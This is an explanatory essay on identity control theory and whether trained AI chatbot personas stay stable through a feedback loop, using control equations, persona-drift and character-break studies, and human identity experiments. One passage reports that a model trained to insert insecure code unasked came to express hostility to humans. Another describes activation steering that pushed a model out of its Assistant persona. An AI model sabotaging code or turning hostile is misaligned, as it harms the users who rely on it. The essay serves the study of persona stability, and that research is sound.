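# Identity standards as feedback controllers and the stability of trained AI personas

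## Identity control theory and trained personas

Identity control theory is a sociological account of how people maintain a sense of who they are. The American sociologist Peter Burke gave it its present form in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the theory, a person carries a stored standard of who they are, compares it with how they seem to be coming across, and acts to correct any mismatch. AI developers train chatbots to present a steady character, but the chatbots sometimes slip out of character. Hardly anyone has asked directly whether a feedback loop like Burke's keeps these characters stable.

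A teacher sees herself as fair. A pupil tells her in front of the class that she has favourites. She doesn't believe it, but the remark bothers her. The following week she covers the names on the essays before marking them and hands out the marking scheme so everyone can see how she awarded the points. The grumbling stops, and she keeps the new routine and thinks no more about it.

### Burke's loop

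In *A Sociological Approach to Self and Identity*, Stets and Burke describe a four-part feedback loop that starts whenever a situation activates an identity. The first part is the identity standard, the stored set of meanings that define who a person is in that situation. For the teacher, it includes "fair", and presumably "knowledgeable" and "strict".

The second component is the input, or perception, which is the teacher's reading of how she is currently coming across. Much of it consists of her impressions of what other people think of her, which sociologists call reflected appraisals. Stets and Burke cite a 1979 review by Shrauger and Schoeneman, which found that people's views of themselves resemble what they think others think of them more than what others actually think. The teacher's loop would therefore respond if she believed her class resented her, even wrongly, but not to resentment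 she didn't notice.

The third component is the comparator, which computes the error, the difference between perception and standard. Stets and Serpe, in *Identity Theory*, describe this process as mostly unconscious and automatic until the gap grows large. The last component is the output, which is behaviour that conveys something about who one is. Covering the names on the essays counts as output because of how it looks to the class and to her. The pupil's remark was a disturbance, an outside influence that would have shifted her perceived identity had she done nothing. Once perception and standard match again, the identity is verified.

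The loop holds the perception steady. The teacher's marking changed a good deal, but her sense of coming across as fair returned to where it began. The same standard can therefore produce different behaviour in different situations. Stets and Burke give the example of a woman who views herself as strong. If others seem to agree, she carries on as before, but if they seem to find her weak, she acts stronger. A simpler theory, in which an identity just produces matching behaviour, would predict the same behaviour in both cases.

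According to Stets and Serpe, people feel bad when others rate them above their identity standard as well as below it, and when rated above it they temper what they are doing. A teacher whose colleagues began to treat her as more impartial than she considers herself would, on this view, feel uneasy and ease off a little. The theory therefore differs from the more familiar idea that people simply like to be well thought of. Stets and Serpe count emotion as a fifth part of the loop. It signals how well input and standard agree, and bad feeling adds to the pressure to act.

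*Relationships Among Multiple Identities* (Burke, 2001) adds a second, slower mechanism for cases where behaviour fails to bring the perception in line with the standard. While behaviour moves the perception toward the standard, the standard also shifts toward the perception. If pupils kept calling the teacher unfair for years, whatever she did, she would come to think of herself as somewhat less fair, and she might also give up teaching. Burke also notes that an identity has no effect unless the situation activates it, and that two active identities that demand opposite meanings cannot both be verified, because moving toward one means moving away from the other.

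People also differ in how hard they push back. Stets and Burke use "commitment" to mean the total pressure to keep perceptions in line with a given standard. This is close to what control engineers call loop gain, the strength of the correction around the whole loop per unit of error.

### From Powers to Burke

With Judy Tully in 1977, and alone in 1980, Burke argued that identity and behaviour are linked because they share meanings. A student who thinks of himself as academic goes to class and takes notes, and one who thinks of himself as sociable goes to parties. This early account had no feedback loop. It explains why conduct fits an identity but not much about what happens when someone challenges that identity.

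In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (2005, first published in 1973), William Powers sets out the theory that living things act to keep what they perceive close to internal reference values. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) explains that mainstream control engineering mostly regulates a system's outputs in a single loop, whereas Powers used a hierarchy of loops to control inputs. In Burke's version of the hierarchy, a higher loop's output sets the standard for the loops below it rather than acting on the world directly. For example, a teacher's general wish to be a decent person might set how fair they have to be when teaching.

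In a comment printed with the second edition of Powers's book, Burke calls understanding it a "eureka" experience and describes how he applied its terms to identity. Identities became reference signals, and reflected appraisals, which sociologists had discussed for decades, became the perceptions that the comparator takes in. Behaviour became a way of countering disturbances. The sociologist David Heise had already borrowed from Powers for affect control theory, which Kent McClelland, another contributor to that edition, dates to the mid-1970s. Heise's theory is closely related to Burke's but relies more on meanings shared by a whole culture, while Burke's leaves room for those of a person or a group. *The Long Run* (2026), a lecture published in *Social Psychology Quarterly*, surveys fifty years of work on identity theory.

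### How a language model gets a persona

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers adjust the network's weights, its billions of internal parameters, until it predicts human writing well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A network that predicts a vast body of such text well has therefore learned to write many characters.

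None of these is an assistant yet. The simplest way to get one is to write the input as a dialogue, with a user's question followed by a label that opens the Assistant's turn, and let the model continue. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the question, so that a helpful answer became the most likely continuation.

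Post-training makes the character more dependable by changing the weights. According to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, it usually includes further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Some developers also explicitly train for personality. Anthropic's *Claude Character* describes "character training", which the company first used for Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. A persona is the character that a model presents, including its traits, values, manner and account of itself. Post-training produces the Assistant persona, the default helpful character of a chat model.

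Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters a model learns in pre-training. Part of their evidence is that training a model to insert insecure code into its answers unasked can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. This wider change does not appear when the training prompts include an open request for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training shifts the model's picture of who the Assistant is, because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, unlike someone who writes bad code on request. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the network has any agency of its own outside the character.

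That uncertainty matters for a control theory of personas because a corrective loop, if one exists, could be a property of the network or part of the character. Human writing often depicts people defending their idea of themselves. A model that has learned to write such people could reproduce the teacher's reaction as part of a character, without a dedicated mechanism for keeping the Assistant stable. This is an inference from the two theories; Marks and colleagues do not discuss Burke's loop.

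In an ordinary chat deployment, the model's weights stay fixed after training, and everything that varies between conversations comes in as text. This text usually starts with a system prompt, instructions from the operator that may give the model a name, a job and a personality, followed by the conversation so far. The model processes all of it again for each reply, although servers store some intermediate results to save time. Natangelo (2025) concludes that such systems have no persistent state, since each reply rebuilds its context from scratch. *The Identity Kernel Hypothesis*, a forum post, goes further and argues that a stable identity cannot arise from this process alone.

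The further step seems premature. A feedback loop needs a way for the effects of an action to return as input, and the transcript provides one, since the text the model reads next includes its last reply and the user's reaction. The transcript can therefore carry state between replies even though the network keeps none. It remains unclear whether the model uses this state to correct itself.

System prompt and conversation history normally work together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a case where they diverged. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could reach the user on Discord. The agent had been handling "heartbeats", regular automatic messages that prompt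 it to check for tasks, and Fraile Navarro at first suspected that these had gradually eroded the persona.

The fault lay in the software around the model, which sent the persona description only on the first turn of a session but kept the conversation history. When the description was in the system prompt on every turn, 46 test probes produced no failures, including one that replayed the original conversation word for word. Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose, and 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the description every turn. A single heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen had no greater effect.

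The conversation history still mattered. In 20 sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a rich human exchange with Paul and then removed the description, and the next reply never treated Paul as a stranger. Restoring the description at the moment of the probe recovered the persona in all 10 sessions tested. A prompted persona can therefore last at least one turn without its description if the conversation has kept it active. When the persona fails, the model says "I'm Claude", reverting to the character it got from post-training rather than to a random one.

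### Drift, breaks and the question of correction

Activations are the internal numerical states that a model computes as it processes and produces text. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to those activations, without changing its weights or prompt. Lu and colleagues told the open model Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name. Without steering, it gave its name as Qwen and described itself as a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

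Persona drift is the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from its persona during a conversation. In an early study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), Choi, Hong and colleagues had models talk about personal themes over many turns and found that larger models drifted more. Assigning a persona did not reliably reduce the drift. Lu and colleagues have since linked drift to subject matter. They had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to fifteen turns, and used activations to measure how Assistant-like each reply was. Replies stayed close to the Assistant throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

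A character break is a point at which the model speaks or acts as another character, or drops traits central to its persona. Paul's reply on Discord was easy to recognise as a break because the agent spoke of Paul in the third person, but breaks can be much less obvious. In the original incident, the user protested ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate") and the agent went back to chatting normally. Fraile Navarro tried the same protest on 37 affected sessions, and 13 of them returned to ordinary conversation. In a further experiment, agents that seemed to have recovered in this way were asked who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents whose system prompt had been intact throughout, so normal-looking behaviour is weak evidence that a persona has returned.

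A persona may stay stable through a long conversation because something corrects its deviations as they arise, as the teacher corrected hers, or because nothing has pushed it to deviate. A teacher whom nobody accuses also goes on marking as she always has, so her marks alone don't show whether she would have reacted to an accusation. The steadiness of coding conversations is ambiguous in the same way. So are the 46 clean probes with Paul's prompt in place, because the prompt may act as a standard against which the model checks itself, or it may push the model toward Paul afresh on every turn without any checking.

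One result from Lu and colleagues suggests that trained personas may not correct their own drift. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how much this changed from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and much less on where the model stood before. If that is right, a model that drifts from the Assistant persona during a talk about consciousness and returns when the user asks for a checklist has not necessarily corrected anything, because a request for a checklist calls for Assistant-like text anyway. The figures don't rule out correction, however. They give shares of the variation and not its size, so some correction could still be making every swing smaller than it would otherwise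 be.

Evidence of a restoring force, a tendency for a deviation to shrink because it is a deviation, would settle the question. To find one, an experimenter has to make the persona deviate and see whether it returns further toward its usual behavior than the next message alone would bring it. A restoring force would not by itself establish Burke's loop, which also needs a standard, a perception and a comparison between them.

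### A theory made for people

Burke and the others built the theory for human beings, who have feelings, keep relationships for years and hold positions in families and workplaces, and several parts of the theory depend on these facts. Commitment, for example, grows with the number of people one would lose by giving up a role, and a chat model has no obvious equivalent. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that fits identity control theory to a language model's conversations. Any claim that a model has an identity standard or seeks verification is therefore an inference that has to rest on experiments designed to answer other questions.

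The related work closest in theoretical origin is *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020), which builds Heise's theory into a dialogue system. The theory scores people, roles and actions on three scales (good or bad, powerful or weak, lively or quiet) and measures how far the impression created by an event lies from what the culture takes for granted. The theory can then be used to find the action that would make this gap smallest. Because the designers built the feedback loop into the system, it cannot show whether ordinary training produces one. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) has the same limitation. It proposes a design in which an agent stores a short file of core values, style markers and forbidden behaviours, and periodically compares its current behaviour with the file to detect drift.

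Other researchers have applied different theories of identity to language models. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Stella Ting-Toomey's identity negotiation theory to analyse 22,374 Reddit discussions about Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. They focus on what users want from the characters and what users do to shape them. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) draw on identity economics and on self-categorization theory, which holds that different situations bring out different identities in the same person. They argue that simulated people with one fixed profile cannot reproduce how a particular person changes from setting to setting. Their account concerns which identity a situation calls up, whereas Burke's loop begins once an identity is active and something disturbs it.

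## How a feedback loop holds a variable steady

Burke describes his loop in words, but he took it from perceptual control theory, which is mathematical. The theory's equations give how much of a disturbance a loop of a given strength fails to cancel, and a turn-by-turn version shows how quickly an error fades. The theory also includes an experimental test for control, which is necessary because many things stay steady without a controller.

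### The loop in four equations

Powers, Abbott and colleagues, in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give each part of the loop a linear equation:

- Input: p = Ki × Qi
- Comparator: e = r − p
- Output: Qo = Ko × e
- Environment: Qi = Kf × Qo + Kd × D

Qi is the input quantity, the thing in the world that the system senses. p is the perception of Qi, r is the standard, e is the error, Qo is the output and D is the disturbance. Each K is a constant that converts one quantity into the next. Ko, for example, is the output the system produces per unit of error. For the teacher accused of favouritism, Qi would be the reception she gets from the class, Qo the effort she puts into her marking, and D the pupil's remark.

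Once the loop has settled, all four equations hold at the same time, and substituting one into another gives

p = KiKoKf × (r − p) + KiKd × D

The product KiKoKf is the loop gain, G. Collecting the terms in p gives

p = r × G/(1 + G) + KiKd × D/(1 + G)

Without feedback, the disturbance would shift the perception by KiKd × D. Feedback divides that shift by 1 + G. As the gain G grows, the shift approaches zero and G/(1 + G) approaches 1, so the perception approaches the standard.

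Suppose the standard is 10, the disturbance is −4, and every constant except Ko equals 1, so that Ko alone sets the gain.

| Loop gain | Perception with no disturbance | Perception with a disturbance of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 9.86 |

The disturbance lowers the variable by 2 points at a gain of 1, 0.4 at a gain of 9 and 0.04 at a gain of 99. The rest of the shortfall would remain without the disturbance, because this kind of loop produces output only while there is some error. At a gain of 9, an error of 1.4 produces an output of 12.6, which the disturbance reduces to 8.6. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) describes how a loop that has to work against something settles with an error just large enough to maintain its output.

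When the gain is high, its exact value hardly affects the perception. In the example, cutting the gain from 99 to 49 lowers the perception only from 9.86 to 9.72. According to Powers and colleagues, the engineer H. S. Black realised on the ferry to work in August 1927 that negative feedback could therefore make telephone amplifiers almost immune to variations in their vacuum tubes.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, estimated the gain of human loops. He sat people in front of a screen and asked them to hold a bar of light level with a handle while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. For most practised subjects the gain came out at 30 or more, which would let through about 3 percent of each disturbance. (He writes the gain with a minus sign, because the feedback opposes the error.)

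On a mailing list in 1992, Jeff Hunter disputed that such figures were typical, arguing that most control systems in living things are much looser. Powers (1992), in *Loose control systems*, replied that most of the loops he and his colleagues had measured had gains well over 30, and some had reached 200. He thought a gain of 0.5 was hardly worth having, since it would leave two thirds of a disturbance uncorrected. But his measurements mostly concern people doing things they are good at, and the equations work just as well for weak loops. If chatbots do have a corrective loop, there is no reason to expect it to be as strong as those measured in skilled people.

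### The loop in turns

The equations above describe a loop that has already settled. A conversation moves in turns, and a simple way to follow an error from one turn to the next is

e(t+1) = (1 − k) × e(t) + d

Here e(t) is the error at turn t, k is the share of that error the system removes before the next turn, and d is the new error an outside push adds each turn. Without a push, d is zero and each turn multiplies the error by 1 − k. An error of 4 then changes as follows.

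| k | Error over successive turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | no correction |
| 0.25 | 4, 3, 2.25, 1.69 | smooth return |
| 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | return in one step |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | shrinking oscillation |
| 2 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | endless oscillation |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | growing oscillation |

When k is above 1, the loop overcorrects, like someone who turns a slow shower too hot, gets scalded and then turns it too cold. The swings still die down if k is below 2, but above 2 they grow, because each correction overshoots by more than the error that prompted it.

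Now suppose that a push adds d to the error on every turn. The error, e, grows until the system removes as much each turn, k × e, as the push adds. It settles at d/k, the steady offset. With k = 0.25 and d = 1, an error that starts at zero goes to 1, 1.75, 2.31 and 2.73, and levels off at 4. If the push then stops, the error falls to 3, 2.25 and 1.69, halving about every 2.4 turns.

With k = 0, the same push adds 1 to the error each turn for as long as it lasts. After ten turns the error is 10, and it stays at 10 when the push ends. An experimenter can't tell this from correction with a single measurement, because an error of 4 could be a loop's steady offset or an uncorrected system's error on its fourth turn. The experimenter has to keep pushing to see whether the error levels off, or stop and see whether it shrinks. So when a persona has moved some way from its usual character and stays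 there, a loop may be holding it at that distance against a steady push.

In the turn-by-turn version, a strong loop that reacts in full at every step is unstable. Powers showed that if the output jumps all the way to the level set by the latest error, the loop settles only when the gain is smaller than 1, which is too weak to be much use. He fixed this by letting the output move only a fraction K of the way at each step, which makes k in the formula above equal to K × (1 + G). With a gain of 9, the loop settles in one step if K is 0.1 and swings back and forth forever if K is 0.2. If K is 0.025, k is 0.25 and the loop settles smoothly, at the same error of 1.4 as in the earlier example.

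A loop with higher gain therefore has to respond more slowly, which Marken describes in *The Study of Living Control Systems* as a general rule for any control system that works properly. But delay alone does not prevent good control. When Powers and colleagues fitted a feedback model to a person following a moving target with a mouse, the best fit included a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and acting. The model's movements differed from the person's by 3.6 percent of the target's range, compared with 6 percent for a model with no delay.

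Some controllers leave no steady offset against a constant disturbance, because their output keeps building up until the error is gone. Powers suspected that people use loops of this kind in visual tasks. These loops still lag behind a disturbance that keeps growing. If a persona returned fully to normal under a constant push, a controller could therefore still be acting on it. All these results assume that the standard doesn't change, that the output can grow as large as necessary, and that no other controller is acting on the same variable.

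### Testing for control

*Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (Powers, 1995) sets out a procedure for testing whether a system controls a variable. The experimenter disturbs the variable and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves much less than that, something must be opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter has to trace the opposition to the system's own actions. Finally, the experimenter stops the system from sensing the variable, for instance by blindfolding a person. If the opposition ends, the system was controlling the variable; otherwise, the experimenter has picked the wrong one.

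The procedure requires no theory of how the system works internally. It also reverses the usual logic of an experiment, because a disturbance that has exactly its predicted effect counts against the hypothesis.

Powers counts an effect as "much less" than predicted if it is at least ten times smaller, which corresponds to a loop gain of at least 9 in the equations above. A loop with a gain of 1 would halve the effect of every disturbance and still fail this test, so an experimenter looking for weak control would do better to measure the reduction than to apply a cut-off.

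One of the 1978 experiments shows the whole procedure. A screen displayed four bars of light, each moved by its own random disturbance. A single handle also moved all four, two upwards and two downwards. Powers asked the subject to choose any bar and hold it steady. He then compared how much each bar had varied with how much it would have varied if the handle movements had been unrelated to the disturbances. The chosen bar varied far less than expected, while the other three varied about as much as expected. The subject lost control of the chosen bar when Powers covered it with cardboard, but not when he covered the others.

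In a further experiment, Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Some kept two bars level with each other while both drifted up and down. An observer who measured either bar alone would have found no control. Similarly, a chatbot persona's tone and vocabulary could vary a great deal from reply to reply while something more abstract, such as its honesty, held steady, and an experimenter who measured only the tone would miss it.

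The procedure also works outside the laboratory, though less completely. Powers and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which researchers played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker near beavers. The beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker, which suggests that they act to keep that sound as quiet as possible and that this is partly why they build dams. To finish the test, the researchers would have needed beavers that couldn't hear the loudspeaker.

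Applying the procedure to a language model raises two problems. First, the effect of a disturbance is hard to predict. The computer in the 1978 experiment had an exact record of how far each disturbance pushed each bar, but no comparable rule gives the effect of a hostile message on a persona, so an experimenter has to estimate it from other conversations. Second, it is hard to block the model's perception of a deviation without removing the deviation itself. The cardboard hid the bar while it kept moving, but deleting an out-of-character reply from an ordinary chat transcript removes both the deviation and the model's only record of it. An experimenter may need to produce the deviation another way, for example by steering the model's activations.

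### Steady things that are not controllers

A cup on a table stays where it is all day because nobody touches it. If someone pushes it, it moves the full distance of the push and stays there, as in the case of k = 0, so nothing is controlling its position.

A ball in a bowl is harder to rule out because it does come back. If the bowl holds thick oil, the ball rolls slowly to the bottom without overshooting, and its distance from the bottom roughly follows the turn-by-turn formula with a k between 0 and 1. If someone keeps pressing on the ball, it even settles at a steady offset from the bottom. So even a close fit to the formula doesn't prove that a system compares anything with a standard. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, mentions a future president of the American Society for Cybernetics who missed this difference and thought that purposeful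 behaviour could be explained in the way that gravity explains a drop of water sliding down a slope.

The ball comes back because of the shape of the bowl, without anything sensing the ball's position. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* calls this kind of passive resistance "buffering" and gives the example of an insulated wall. The wall slows changes in a room's temperature but can't keep the room warmer than the average outdoor temperature, whereas a heater with a thermostat can.

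A feedback loop also differs from a ball in a bowl in having a standard that can be reset. Turning a thermostat's dial makes it hold a new temperature, but someone has to tilt or reshape the bowl to move the ball's resting place. A fever works like turning the dial. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains that people at the start of a fever shiver and reach for blankets, even though they are already warmer than normal, because their body's target temperature has gone up.

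An obstacle can also help show whether a system is controlling a variable. Marken retells William James's comparison of iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. A card placed in between keeps the filings from ever reaching the magnet, but Romeo finds a way over the wall between him and Juliet. Finding another route is strong evidence of control. Failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because a control system may have no other route, like a thermostat whose heater has broken.

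Post-training could have made a language model's persona stable in the way a ball in a bowl is stable, rather than in the way a thermostat holds a temperature. If Assistant-like text is the most likely continuation of most conversations, a model that has drifted will tend to return to producing it without comparing its output with a standard. This is an inference from how language models work.

A system can also stay steady by giving a fixed response to each input. Principia Cybernetica Web describes a heating system that uses an outdoor sensor to start when the weather turns cold, before the room has cooled. This works until someone switches on the oven and the room gets too hot because the heating keeps running. A disturbance that the fixed response doesn't cover can therefore reveal it. A car's cruise control, by contrast, senses only the car's speed, so it can cope with hills, headwinds,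 a heavy trailer and a leaking tyre without a separate response to each.

With familiar disturbances, a controller can look like a set of fixed responses. In the 1978 experiments, the handle's correlation was normally above .99 with the disturbance, which the subjects could not see, and below .1 with the bar, which they could see. Anyone who recorded only the disturbances and the handle movements would have concluded that one triggered the other. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioral illusion. A close match between what users write and how a chatbot replies could therefore come from either a controller or a set of fixed responses.

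The turn-by-turn formula doesn't distinguish a controller from a system that responds to each message afresh, either. Such a system carries no error forward, which in the formula looks the same as k = 1, where a controller removes the whole error in one step. Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's closeness to the Assistant depends mainly on the latest message fits both. One way to tell them apart is to send the same message after an in-character reply and after an out-of-character one. A system that responds afresh would reply the same way both times, while a controller's reply in the out-of-character case should include something that works against the deviation, such as a retraction.

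## What studies of people show about identity control

In 1982 the psychologists Swann and Hill published an experiment on how people react when someone misjudges them. They selected participants who saw themselves as dominant or submissive, and each played a guessing game with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two players took turns as leader and assistant. During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead the next few games, and the partner remarked that the participant seemed dominant or, in other cases, submissive.

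Swann reports in *Identity Negotiation* that participants mostly let a remark about them pass if it fit their view of themselves, but objected and tried to prove it wrong if it didn't. People who thought of themselves as dominant became more forceful after hearing that they seemed submissive, and those who thought of themselves as submissive became meeker after hearing the opposite. A theory without a feedback loop would not predict this reaction.

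Only some participants had the chance to respond to the remark. The others heard it and had no further contact with the partner. Everyone then rated their own dominance again, and the ratings shifted much more among those who couldn't respond. Their ratings show how far the remark moves people's self-ratings when nothing opposes it, which is a baseline that Powers's test for control requires. Because the groups differed only in the chance to act, the comparison also shows that people's actions opposed the remark's effect.

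The questionnaire, though, asked people what they were like, not how they thought they were coming across, so in Burke's terms it measured something closer to the standard than to the perception. The experiment therefore shows that people act to protect their standard, but not that their perception returned to it.

Swann uses the result to explain why laboratory researchers had often changed people's self-ratings with a few minutes of false feedback, while therapists could fail to change a client's self-view in months. He argues that laboratory participants usually have no chance to dispute the feedback, and that any change fades once they return to friends and colleagues who treat them as before.

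### Resisting a flattering label

Burke's theory predicts that people will resist a label that is more flattering than their view of themselves, as well as one that is less flattering, and a few experiments have found this. Swann describes one from 1972, in which Marecek and Mettee told people with low self-esteem that they had succeeded at a task. Those who were certain of their low opinion of themselves did badly afterwards, apparently on purpose, while those who were unsure of it tried to do well again. In later studies, too, people resisted contradictory feedback more when they were more certain of their self-view, as if certainty raised the loop gain.

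Stets and Burke review two more recent experiments in a chapter of *Advances in Group Processes* (Thye, Kalkhoff and Lawler, 2025). In both, people bargained over resources in networks of four. In the first, from 2017, participants who saw themselves as very fair asked for less after hearing that they weren't being fair. Those who didn't see themselves as particularly fair asked for more after hearing that they were being very fair. The second reaction is hard to explain as a wish to look good.

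In the other experiment, from 2020, people who saw themselves as highly dominant and were told otherwise demanded more in each negotiation. They also rated themselves as less dominant afterwards. Their behaviour and their standard moved in opposite directions, which narrowed the gap between the standard and the feedback from both sides. In *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024) found across four studies with 1,438 people that self-views shift more when this gap is larger and when the feedback is worse than the self-view.

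There is less evidence about whether people compare feedback with their identity standard. In a 1986 experiment that Swann describes, a student clinician gave a fake diagnosis to people who saw themselves as emotional or unemotional. In another room, supposedly for a different study, they then decided whether adjectives described them. Those whose diagnosis contradicted their self-view answered faster than the rest, but only for adjectives about emotion. A contradiction seems to bring the relevant part of the standard to mind, as one would expect if people check feedback against it.

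A 1990 experiment suggests that this check takes effort. Swann and three colleagues asked people to choose between someone who had judged them favourably and someone who had judged them unfavourably. People with negative self-views tended to pick the critic, but those who had to keep rehearsing a phone number while they chose picked the admirer. Swann (1997) reports that they switched to the critic once they could stop rehearsing. People can easily recognise praise, but they have to compare it with their self-view to notice that it doesn't fit. The result supports the idea of a comparator, but it fits poorly with Stets and Serpe's view that the comparison is mostly automatic.

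### A replication with a different result

A weakness of Swann and Hill's procedure was that the partner made the remark just as the two players had to choose a leader. A submissive woman who was told she seemed dominant therefore had a practical reason to protest, because she might end up in charge. Kaufman's (1989) master's thesis, *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*, removed that reason by having the partner make the remark while the experimenter was out of the room fetching a questionnaire, when no decision depended on it.

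Kaufman tested 80 women from the most and least dominant thirds of a group of 200 students. Before the game, each woman read a letter, supposedly from Princeton researchers, that presented either dominance or submissiveness as the better trait. After the remark, each woman had a minute to respond.

Swann and Hill's pattern did not reappear. The women's earlier views of their own dominance did not affect how strongly they resisted the remark. They tended to resist it when it attributed to them the trait that the letter had criticized. Although all of them had been able to answer the remark, their self-ratings shifted toward it, and also somewhat toward the trait that the letter praised. Kaufman concludes that, given the choice, people improve their self-image rather than confirm it.

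The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because neither effect of the letter is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p < .10 for resistance and p < .08 for self-ratings). The failure to reproduce the original result is a bigger problem for the theory, although a single experiment of this size could miss a real effect.

A defender of the theory could reply that the letter changed the standard. Before the partner made any remark in the game, women who had read a letter praising dominance made 1.17 suggestions per trial, compared with 0.77 among those whose letter praised submissiveness. Perhaps the first group now wanted to come across as dominant and resisted whatever contradicted that. But theorists can explain almost any result if they decide what the standard was after seeing the data. Testing this explanation would require measuring the standard between the letter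 and the remark.

### Emotion, distance and progress

In Burke's theory, people feel bad when they come across as either above or below their identity standard. Stets and Burke, in the volume edited by Thye and colleagues, make the feeling proportional to the square of the error, which is the gap between how someone comes across and their standard. On a ten-point scale, someone who comes across four points above their standard should feel four times as bad as someone who comes across two points below it, because the squared errors are 16 and 4. The sign of the error only determines which way the person has to adjust.

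Several studies have linked non-verification to bad feelings. One, conducted during the pandemic, found more depression and anxiety among people who felt that others, or their own behaviour, didn't reflect who they were. The link could partly run the other way, since someone already depressed may be quicker to feel misunderstood. Laboratory experiments by Stets in 2003 and 2005 did not clearly support the prediction that contradictory feedback hurts more when it comes from someone familiar. In *New Directions in Identity Control Theory*, Stets and Burke (2005) hypothesised that the kind of bad feeling depends on where the discrepancy comes from and on who has more power and status.

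The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a rival account, the control model of affect. As in Burke's theory, a loop closes a gap, but feelings depend on whether the gap is closing faster or slower than the person expected. Suppose two students both think their teachers see them as four points less hard-working than they are, and both gaps are shrinking by one point a week. The first student expected half a point a week, and the second expected two points. Burke's theory predicts that they feel equally bad, while Carver and Scheier's predicts that the first feels good and the second feels bad.

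The two accounts differ most clearly near the end of a correction. A loop that removes a quarter of the remaining error each week makes smaller absolute gains as the error shrinks. The predictions below assume that the student expects to gain 0.7 points every week.

| Week | Gap | Progress that week | Feeling, if it follows the gap | Feeling, if it follows progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | bad | good |
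| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | less bad | slightly good |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.56 | least bad | slightly bad |

Trettevik (2015), in *The Effect of Identities and Expectations on Emotions, Behavior, and Cognitive Changes*, tested both accounts on college students over a ten-week term. In surveys, students reported how they thought others saw them in light of their exam grades, and whether this was changing as fast as they had expected. The gap and the rate of progress independently affected how the students felt, and *Identities, Goals, and Emotions*, a journal article on the study, draws the same conclusion. The gap and the rate of progress also affected the students' behaviour and self-views.

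So a bad mood is an ambiguous sign of error, because the student may be far from her standard, or close to it but approaching more slowly than she had hoped. The study also followed students through ordinary exams rather than giving them false feedback, so some of the effect may come from other things that go with a bad grade, such as worry about a scholarship.

### Tightness of control

Apart from their gain, loops can differ in how large an error has to be before they respond at all, which is known as tightness of control. A simple way to include it is to give the loop a tolerance, w:

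- if the error is no larger than w, the output is zero
- if the error is larger than w, the output is Ko × (error − w)

Two people with the same Ko and an error of 2 can respond differently if their tolerances differ. Someone with a tolerance of 0.5 acts on the remaining 1.5, while someone with a tolerance of 3 does nothing, because he corrects his perceived identity only when it is more than three points from the standard in either direction. An experimenter who tested him with only small disturbances would conclude that he had no control loop, and could make the same mistake about a chatbot.

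In *Dispersion of Identity Meanings*, Cantwell (2011) tested whether it matters how tightly people control an identity. She surveyed students in a large earth sciences course three times during the first five weeks of term, around an exam. She asked them the various ways they would describe their own academic responsibility, and counted a narrow range of answers as tight control. She also asked how friends and parents would see them, given their grade.

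When the grade didn't match their self-view, students with tightly controlled identities felt worse and adjusted their behaviour more than students with loosely controlled ones. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that tightness is separate from gain. A student who reacts strongly to a bad grade may have a narrow tolerance, or she may have a higher gain, meaning that she responds more strongly to every point of error. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to compare reactions to gaps of many sizes between grade and self-view. A narrow tolerance makes people start reacting at smaller gaps, whereas a higher gain makes their reactions grow faster once they start.

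### Affect control theory

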